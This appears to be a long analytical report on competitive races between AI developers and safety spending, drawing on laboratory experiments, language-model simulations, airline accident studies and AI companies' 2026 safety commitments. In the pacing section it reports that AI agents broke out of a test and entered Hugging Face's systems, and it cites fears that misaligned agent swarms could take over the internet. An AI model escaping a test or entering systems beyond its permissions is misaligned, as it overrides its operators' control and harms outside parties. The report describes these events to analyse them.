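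Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo report in their 2008 working paper, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, that players invested most when they were close together. Quantal response could account for this, largely without assuming that players wanted to beat each other for its own sake. But λ is estimated from the data, so a forecaster has to guess its value for a new race, and in the table that guess matters as much as the risk does.

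### Effort when tied, ahead or behind

Kassab and Xie had 94 people play 470 two-player races to a target of 16 points. In each round, a player could invest nothing, one point at a cost of 0.2, or two points at a cost of 0.8. If both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The winner received a prize of 20, which the players split if they reached the target at the same time with the same score.

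In equilibrium, tied players both invest two points. Once one player is at least two points ahead, the follower gives up and the leader continues but invests only one point. The players' average effort followed the predicted order, but the differences were much smaller than predicted.

| Position at the start of the round | Equilibrium effort | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
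|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 (if two or more points ahead) | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 (if two or more points behind) | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Followers usually did not give up when the gap was small. At two points behind, they made the maximum investment 61% of the time and gave up 21% of the time. At four points behind, they gave up 53% of the time, and at five or more, about 94%. Leaders also invested more than they needed to. In long races that began with a two-point gap, players lost about 20% of their available earnings, whereas the equilibrium predicts no loss.

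Overall, 62.4% of choices matched the equilibrium, and players matched it more often with practice. Excluding one-point gaps, where the equilibrium involves randomising, the average player's match rate rose from 44% to 52% between the first and second halves of sessions that started with long races, and from 50% to 68% in the other sessions. A strategic model may therefore describe experienced players better than beginners, but firms rarely get as much practice as ten similar races in two hours.

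Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Damiano Silipo (2005) in which players could cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. If firms behave the same way, an agreement to go slowly would be most likely to break down late in a race, when the technology may be most dangerous.

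### A race with Safe and Unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han added the safety choice. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and paired them as companies racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each participant chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The two then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

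Choosing Unsafe also earned more points right away. Two Safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could save an Unsafe choice for a known last round.

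As in Han and colleagues' model, a player's risk of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The loser kept the points from each round.

The experiment used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected earnings, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, for players who never change their choice. It also shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards, as a share of all their choices in those rounds.

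| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Observed Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They first predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference between the two groups was close to zero. With groups of this size, the data can exclude a large effect but not one of about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict how people raced. Before the race, participants had chosen among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a very uncertain one, and these choices had no significant relation to their behaviour in the race.

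The researchers added the 10% risk treatment after revising their model, which then predicted clearer differences at low risk. Participants chose Unsafe more often at 10% than at 60% (p = 0.027) or 90% (p = 0.016), but these tests treat two people who raced each other as independent. The groups also differed in more than risk, because the researchers collected the 10% data in a separate wave. About 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that account for pairing, nationality and other traits, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant.

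### What predicted Unsafe choices

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how the races unfolded. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The table shows the fullest version of this regression, and the last column gives each coefficient as a multiplier for the odds of choosing Unsafe, with a 95% interval.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | Effect on the odds of Unsafe |
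|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.192 | × 1.83 (1.26 to 2.67) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.149 | × 0.74 (0.56 to 1.00) |
| Own first choice was Unsafe | 0.217 | 0.116 | × 1.24 (0.99 to 1.56) |

The first row applies to a participant in an average position who chose Safe in the last round. If that person had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise it to about 65%. This is the most reliable of the three results, but its size depends on the method. The mixed-effects model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, and the coefficient drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Part of the original association may therefore exist because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout the race.

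The evidence for an effect of position is much weaker, although this effect gives the paper its title. The coefficient in the table applies only when both players were Safe in the last round, and its p-value is 0.048. Without the first choice in the regression, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. If the participant had just been Unsafe, the same regression implies the opposite effect, with each step ahead multiplying the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 1.2. In simpler versions of the regression that estimate a single effect for everyone, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly.

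The confusion arises partly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. Players who generally prefer speed will tend to lead and to choose Unsafe again, which can hide or reverse any caution that leading causes. To separate this preference from the effect of leading, an experimenter could give one player a random head start, much as Kassab and Xie varied the starting positions in their races.

The first choice was more clearly associated with later play in the simplest regression (0.291, p < 0.05) than in the fullest one. The regression's pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, is only 0.04, so all these predictors together leave most of the variation from round to round unexplained.

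### The four-strategy model

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han used their copying model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that match the rival after starting Safe or Unsafe. With strong selection, the model predicts an abrupt change in the share of Unsafe choices between risk levels. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and give the predicted shares as 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three risk levels. The participants' shares were 64%, 56% and 56%, which are far from these predictions and show no abrupt change.

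Calculating players should also have avoided Unsafe at the highest risk. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies is for both players to start Safe and then match each other. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn 6.8 each on average. A player who instead starts Safe and then matches an Unsafe rival loses the prize but never risks a setback, and earns 16.6. Staying behind is better here because the loser faces no danger, unlike in a disaster that hurt every firm.

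The copying model fits the data much better when selection is very weak. In the best fit, β is 0.01 and 5% of strategy changes are random. At that β, a player would have only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own, a difference of half the prize. In the strong-selection version, β is 2 and the player is practically certain to copy it.

Weak selection fits partly because it predicts little. With no selection at all, the four strategies would be equally common and half of all choices would be Unsafe at every risk level. The observed Unsafe shares are only 6 to 14 percentage points above 50%. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing how people behaved, and adjusted the selection strength to match that behavior. The fit shows that noisy copying can produce these averages, but does not independently test whether people copied.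 As in the experiments of Breitmoser and colleagues, theory predicted a sharp change but people responded weakly.

### Which rule the players used

Nearly every kind of decision-maker might respond to a rival's Unsafe choice by choosing Unsafe too. A calculating player might expect more Unsafe choices from the rival and match them to protect a share of the prize. A copying player would see that the rival had just earned 2.4 while a Safe choice earned 0.6. A player who looked only at its own results would notice that Safe had earned 0.6 instead of the usual 1. Fernández Domingos and Han point to another possible explanation, reciprocity. People in repeated games commonly return good or bad treatment.

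An experiment could separate some of these explanations by making Unsafe pay less than Safe in each round while keeping it the faster choice. Players who copy or repeat whatever just paid well would then have no reason to answer Unsafe with Unsafe, but a calculating player would still have one if the final prize were large enough.

A stronger position effect would also have been ambiguous. A participant with no chance of catching up gains 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and runs no risk because only winners suffer setbacks. A follower could therefore choose Unsafe just for the points, without any fear of falling behind. In Kassab and Xie's races, where speed cost money, followers reduced their effort instead. Both results could apply to the same company, because a firm that is far behind might cut both its research budget and its safety budget.

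The experiment provides little evidence about several other predictions in the table comparing the four kinds of firm. Participants played only one race and learned of a setback only at the end, so they could not become more careful after an accident or less careful after a quiet period. Every participant also had a rival. Because Unsafe paid more in every round even before counting the prize, some participants might have chosen it just as often without competition.

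### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues replaced the participants with language models. They tested seven hosted model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All seven played the two-player race against copies of themselves, and two of the OpenAI models also played in groups of three to five.

Before interpreting the choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether a model could follow the game. Their main comprehension audit used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up a round's payoffs perfectly, but it identified the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The audit does not show how well the seven newer models understood the game.

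Over the first five rounds, the seven models' average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Groups with similar averages could still behave very differently. To find out what each group responded to, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's choices and measured how much the predictions depended on each piece of information.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Weight on the rival's last choice | Weight on position in the race |
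|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |

GPT-5.4-nano has the most human-like average of the seven, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer than people but, like them, responded to its rival. These weights should be treated with caution because the statistical model predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices well but did little or no better than chance for the other three rows.

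The models differed more clearly in how they responded to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 50% and 58%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so hardly any of its individual races were close to its 33% average. People's action sequences varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, people's appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

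The results for larger groups are less informative. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races of three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

The wording of the game could affect choices more than its rules. In tests with Qwen, replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters and changing the story around the game altered the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. In another test, describing a company's executive as very risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 points compared with the most cautious description. Among people, measured risk tolerance had made almost no difference.

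### Players as stand-ins for firms

Laboratory participants, often students, and people recruited online have much less at stake than a company does. Kassab and Xie's players earned about 29 Canadian dollars on average for a two-hour session. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a setback cost a winner little more than £2. People may take risks with £2 that a board of directors would not take with a company. A firm also has analysts and months to think, which should bring its decision closer to the calculated answer, but its managers may face pressure from investors that participants did not.

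The percentages therefore don't carry over to companies. Over half of choices were Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90%, but we can't infer from this how many firms would accept such a risk. The weak response to rule changes is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in quite different races with different groups of people. That is a reason to doubt any prediction that firms will switch abruptly when a risk crosses a calculated threshold.

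None of these experiments included a disaster that harms every firm, so they cannot test the models of whether shared danger restrains a race. Fernández Domingos and Han's race has only two speeds, so it cannot test pacing either.

Language models are useful for piloting an experiment cheaply, for example to find confusing instructions before paying human participants. Pham and colleagues do not treat them as replacements for those participants. A language model's choices would be direct evidence about a firm only if the firm let a model make its decisions, and even then the choices could change with the model or the wording of its instructions. Results can also depend on the model and wording in simulations such as that of Dave and colleagues, in which language models set some of the developers' budgets. Modellers should repeat such simulations with several models and wordings before attributing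 a result to competition.

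## Testing the predictions on company records

Company records cover real managers, large sums and serious disasters, but seldom show how much a firm spent on safety. Researchers have therefore mostly studied accidents and inferred from them how much care firms took. Much of this work concerns American airlines, because they must disclose their finances and government agencies record their accidents.

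### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose tested whether an airline's accident rate depended on its operating margin, roughly its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The margin came from the previous year, because a crash itself lowers profit. The statistical model treats accidents as rare random events:

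expected accidents = departures × e^(score).

The score adds up the effects of the margin, flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and the year.

A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half the size of the effect, even though the data cover 726 airline-years averaging 1.35 accidents each. With a tenth as many accidents, the standard error would be about three times as large, and an effect of this size would be undetectable.

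Good management might explain both higher profits and fewer accidents. Rose checked this by comparing each airline only with its own average over the period, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. The table uses the estimates from this comparison to show the effect of a 7.6-point fall in margin.

| Airline size | Change in accident rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +23% | +7% to +42% |
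| Medium | +15% | +4% to +26% |
| Large | +5% | −3% to +15% |

The differences in accidents between small, medium and large airlines could be due to chance. They are much clearer in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra point of margin was associated with about 4% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 3% fewer at medium ones, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines have some discretion over what they report as an incident, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would leave those airlines less room to cut safety spending.

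A calculating airline close to bankruptcy has a reason to skimp on maintenance, because skimping saves money now and its creditors and victims would bear much of the loss from a crash. An airline that follows an aspiration rule might make the same cut after missing its profit target. We cannot tell these explanations apart using Rose's data. The data also measure financial pressure from any source, and only part of it comes from rivals.

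Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes later studies that found effects in opposite directions. Raghavan and Rhoades studied 30 American airlines from 1980 to 2002 and found a pattern much like Rose's, again clearer at the smaller carriers. But Dionne and colleagues studied 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 and found that, among the smaller ones, higher margins went with more accidents.

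The Canadian researchers also had figures for maintenance spending, and small airlines that spent more had fewer accidents. An airline that cuts maintenance raises its margin, at least for a while, so an analyst with only profit figures cannot tell whether a high margin provides money for safety or comes from spending less on it.

### Accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different pattern in data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were very close to its target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that results were above or below the target. The pattern held when Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents.

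A simple aspiration model, in which firms search harder for remedies the further they fall below their targets, does not predict this. If cutting safety is one of the remedies, accidents should be most common at the airlines furthest below their targets and least common at those above them.

A peak at the target requires some reward for reaching it. Suppose the target is a profit of 10, and trimming maintenance saves 1. An airline heading for 9.5 can reach the target by trimming. One heading for 6 would miss it anyway, and one heading for 14 has no need to trim. An airline heading for 10.3 might trim to be sure of staying above the target. A bonus that managers receive only if they hit the target would give them a reason to trim deliberately. Madsen doubts that managers make this choice consciously, and argues that people take risks to achieve goals without realising it.

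Madsen also thinks earlier studies contradicted each other because they looked for a straight-line relationship. If most airlines in a sample are above their targets, higher profits will go with fewer accidents, as Rose found. If most are below, higher profits will go with more accidents, as among the small Canadian airlines. This could reconcile the two results if the samples did differ in this way.

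In a technology race, the target might be a launch date or first place. A firm just short of it would then be the most likely to cut testing, while a firm with no hope of reaching it would have less reason to. But in the strategic model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger is also greatest when firms can see each other's capabilities and are nearly level. Carelessness among close rivals would therefore fit both families of models. A target unrelated to the race, such as an internal quarterly deadline, would better distinguish them, because a firm that cut testing to meet it would not be responding to a rival.

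### Economic pressure and competition

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, studied the whole American airline industry month by month and found that accidents and incidents were more common when fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock-market volatility were higher. This result is less open to the objection about good and bad managers, because bad management can cause both an airline's losses and its accidents, but it can't raise oil prices.

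Stamolampros then compared two explanations. Managers might respond to higher costs by cutting safety, or worried staff might make more mistakes. The study used health and safety violations to measure managers' decisions, and employees' online reviews of their airlines to measure staff morale. The evidence favoured the first explanation. Both measures are indirect, however. For example, a violation may also be a tired employee's mistake.

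These studies concern shortage of money. The obvious test of competition itself is the 1978 deregulation of American airlines, which let new carriers enter and compete on price. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. Savage reports that the new jet airlines of the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones, although those of the early 1990s were. These findings give little support to the simple prediction that more rivals mean less safety. But airlines had to meet federal safety standards throughout, which limited how far competition could reduce safety.

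Airlines also have little to gain by competing on safety. Savage argues that passengers cannot tell which mainstream airline is safer, so they won't pay a higher fare to fly with it. An airline that has a crash does not lose many customers either. One American study estimated the loss at 10 to 15% of a single month's demand. In Taiwan, airlines that had crashes lost about 22% of monthly demand for two and a half months, and their rivals temporarily lost about 5%. In the terms used for race models, the risk a crash poses to sales is mostly private to the airline, with a small part shared by its rivals.

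Savage adds that an airline can become very careless without a visible rise in crashes for several years. Rose's figures suggest that the rise could stay hidden even over a decade. An airline with 1.35 accidents a year would average 13.5 per decade, or 16.6 if carelessness raised its accident rate by 23%, but chance alone typically moves the ten-year total by 3 or 4. The savings from carelessness, by contrast, would appear in the first year's accounts.

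### What firms learn from failures

Three studies of other industries look at what happens after something goes wrong. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway learned mainly from its own experience when its accident record was close to its aspiration level. When the record was far from that level, the railway learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. An adaptive model misses this shift if it assumes that firms learn only from themselves, or that they always learn from every accident in the industry.

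*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) separated the effects of past successes and past failures in the satellite launch industry. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Roth and Erev's basic reinforcement rule cannot produce this result, because under it a payoff of zero changes nothing. The result fits an aspiration rule, in which failure sets off a search. It also fits a calculating organisation, because a failed launch usually reveals a specific fault to repair, while a successful one reveals much less. Launch failures are also hard to miss and engineers investigate them closely, whereas a firm that cuts testing and has no accident has no failure to learn from.

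In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) report a cycle in drug companies' attention to safety. A serious error draws attention to safety, and the attention later drifts back to other goals, such as innovation. This resembles the adaptive prediction for safety spending after an accident. A calculating company could show the same drift if each new drug made old lessons less relevant. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare companies whose products had changed a great deal since the error with companies whose products had not. If attention faded equally fast in both groups, forgetting would be the better explanation.

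### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have no accident record comparable to that of the airlines, and their public statements about safety spending are vague. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) states that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Jon Benton, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Neither statement includes a figure, and the 5% in Gan's model is only an assumption.

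An analyst who wants to measure safety spending from outside has to use substitutes, and all of them have serious weaknesses.

| Possible measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Staff in safety teams | A reorganisation can change the count without changing the work |
| Computing power reserved for safety | The same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful, and a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows |
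| Published safety research | A firm can do the work and keep it private |
| Time between training a model and releasing it | The delay may come from product faults or a shortage of chips |
| Total research and development spending | Company accounts need not separate safety from the rest |

The companies may publish more detailed accounts if they sell shares to the public. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidential paperwork to do so, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Such accounts would show research and development spending as a whole, so the last row of the table would still apply.

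### Promises about computing power and rivals

OpenAI came closest to a measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was for a fixed amount, not a share of future capacity. If the company's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, 20% of the starting amount would be 5% of the total after a year and about 1% after two.

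OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. These accounts concern one team, so they don't show how much computing power OpenAI as a whole gave to safety before or after disbanding it.

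Later policies made the dependence on rivals explicit. A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company change course if other developers lack comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The companies reason that one firm's safeguards protect the public much less if another firm releases an equally dangerous system without them. These clauses permit a change but are not evidence that spending has changed.

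Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision narrows the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives".

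Each of these moves has a plausible strategic explanation and a plausible adaptive one. The entries in the table are hypotheses about the companies' motives.

| Move | Strategic reading | Adaptive reading | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge lapses | Rivals' progress made chips more valuable for products, and nothing bound OpenAI to its promise | Urgent product requests won each time managers shared out chips, and no disaster argued the other way | Dated decisions on computing power, showing whether refusals followed rivals' announcements or missed internal deadlines |
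| Clauses about rivals' safeguards | The company keeps its best reply to a careless rival available, and lets the rival know | The company copies what successful competitors have written | Its response to a rival that drops safeguards but gains no customers, which gives a copying firm nothing to imitate |
| Anthropic ties delay to its lead | A follower that pauses gives up ground while the leader keeps the danger high | Delays had visible costs and no visible benefit, so the old rule came to seem too strict | Whether the company becomes less cautious as soon as it learns that its lead is gone, or only after it loses sales |

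Axios describes a dispute from the same weeks that shows how hard it is to judge which firm's behaviour was more successful. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using them and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. In the following days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A firm that copied whichever rival had done better would have to decide whether to judge Anthropic by the lost contract or the new users.

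### The calls for pacing

In 2026 the heads of several AI developers called for slower progress. The order of events affects which explanation fits. The dates in the table come mainly from Business Standard and from AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic calls for developers to slow or suspend development |
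| July | OpenAI discloses that AI agents broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code |
| July | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry body that would test models and could coordinate a slowdown |
| Late July | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that developers may need to slow down voluntarily |
| About 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" |
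| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI express support |

Amodei gives two reasons for the call. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face incident had also shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei does not think AI development should have slowed down in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from the extra time, but now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

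On a strategic reading, the companies had learned that the danger was greater than they had thought and that delay would do more to improve safety. Both changes favour restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. On an adaptive reading, a frightening near miss set off a search for remedies, as an accident would. Amodei asks every developer to "act as if OAI-HF [the incident] had happened to them", which is a request to learn from another firm's near miss.

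Altman's warning came after OpenAI's incident, while Anthropic's first call came a month before OpenAI disclosed it, which suggests that the incident doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position. But Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents of its own, and it may have known about some of them by June. Each company's internal risk estimates from before and after the incident would help test the explanation. So would its behavior over the next year or two, since a firm that responds to experience would soon begin to cut its extra precautions.

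Some people doubt that safety was the main motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that Amodei's essay was marketing before a sale of shares. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A firm that is ahead has a strategic reason to want everyone to slow down together, whether or not it is worried about safety. Altman, however, told Fortune that the safety situation made 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to sell shares, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. A sincere company and a company protecting its lead would both support a joint slowdown, but they should differ over a slowdown that let rivals catch up first.

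The companies committed to less than they called for. Amodei's essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which makes a firm's behaviour easier to verify but does not by itself slow the firm down. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared. No company's earnings had changed by then, so OpenAI was not copying a practice that had already proved profitable. It may have calculated that matching the commitment would sacrifice little and refusing would look bad, or it may already have favoured the idea, since Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

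Musk thought development was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from misuse of the newest models. It would also lengthen the gap between what a firm has built and what its rivals can see, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An analyst who took less frequent releases as a sign of pacing could therefore be wrong, because firms might still be racing to develop models they haven't released.

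### Anthropic's own theory of its rivals

Anthropic attributes its influence on other companies largely to imitation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a responsible practice spreads because it attracts staff, customers or favourable coverage. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

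This resembles the social learning of Han and colleagues, except that the reward is recruits instead of earnings. Rivals may also adopt a practice because they calculate that they would lose more staff without it. A rival that copies results will adopt a practice after losing candidates over it, while one that calculates may adopt it as soon as Anthropic announces it. Hiring records could show whether the losses came before the adoption. Both mechanisms work only for practices that candidates can see, so neither gives a company a reason to spend more on safety work that nobody outside notices.

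The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two objections. Job applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, which gives other companies a false impression of its value in hiring. And by staying at the front to lead by example, Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that the company's record supports the strategy because it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Measuring those sacrifices would require a dated list with an estimate of the revenue or lead lost each time. One possible entry is Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to limit the release of its Mythos model, which The Business Times attributes to the model's unusual cybersecurity dangers.

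### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

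According to the text, the commitments are meant to give companies, customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. The text sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. At the signing, Trump described a contest with China in which there would probably be no second place. Describing the prize this way gives firms a reason to hurry, even as the government asks them to accept audits.

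A calculating firm could readily sign such an accord. If the controls cost each signatory about the same, they leave the firms' relative positions unchanged, and the firms may gain public trust. An adaptive firm would sign because something had gone wrong and the accord offered a remedy close to the problem. One clause closely fits the adaptive model because it requires controls to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and it came only months after OpenAI's disclosure. But the accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which the incidents behind the pacing calls did not involve, so at least part of it is forward-looking.

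The signatories' later behaviour could help separate the two readings. If one company visibly neglects its audits and suffers no harm, a firm that signed because it expected everyone to comply should reconsider at once. A firm guided by experience would keep its controls until they began to seem unnecessary, perhaps after a long period without incidents.

An analyst could test whether the accord changes anything by comparing the signatories with companies that did not sign. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder. If testing times or audit results improved equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as the summer's incidents or pressure from customers. The comparison would be rough, because the companies chose whether to sign and do not all build the same products. It would also depend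 on the firms publishing comparable figures, which the accord, as IANS and Hindustan Times describe it, does not require.

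## Using the models to judge a safety policy

A safety policy changes something in the race, such as a payoff, a cost, a firm's options or what it knows about its rivals. The same change can raise safety spending if firms calculate and do nothing if they copy. An analyst can check for this in four steps:

1. Name the quantity in the model that the policy changes.
2. Solve the race with and without the change, once for calculating firms and once for copying or experience-led ones.
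3. See whether safety moves in the same direction each time.
4. If it doesn't, find the assumption behind the disagreement and ask whether it holds in the industry.

The first step is easy to get wrong, because one policy can have several versions that change different things.

| Policy | Quantity it changes |
|---|---|
| Binding common rule | The actions open to each firm |
| Disclosure | What firms believe about rivals, or how long progress stays hidden |
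| Audit | The chance that someone discovers Unsafe development |
| Liability | The firm's own loss from an accident |
| Subsidy | The cost of being Safe, or the danger of being Unsafe |

### A fine on Unsafe development

In the reference race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60% risk of a setback, q = 0.6. Both firms are Unsafe in the only equilibrium and earn 0.3 each, though they would earn 0.5 each if both were Safe. If a regulator fines Unsafe firms an average of F per step, an Unsafe firm's payoff falls to 0.6 − F against a Safe rival and to 0.3 − F against an Unsafe one.

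All-Safe becomes an equilibrium once 0.6 − F is no more than 0.5, which requires a fine of at least 0.10. Moving copying firms from an even split toward Safe takes a larger fine. Half of their races are against Safe rivals and half against Unsafe ones, so a Safe firm averages 0.25 and an Unsafe one 0.45 − F. Safe firms therefore earn more only if the fine exceeds 0.20. To rule out the all-Unsafe equilibrium, the fine has to exceed 0.30.

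| Risk of a setback | Fine that makes all-Safe an equilibrium | Fine that moves copying firms to Safe from an even split | Fine that rules out all-Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | None needed | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | None needed | None needed | 0.15 |

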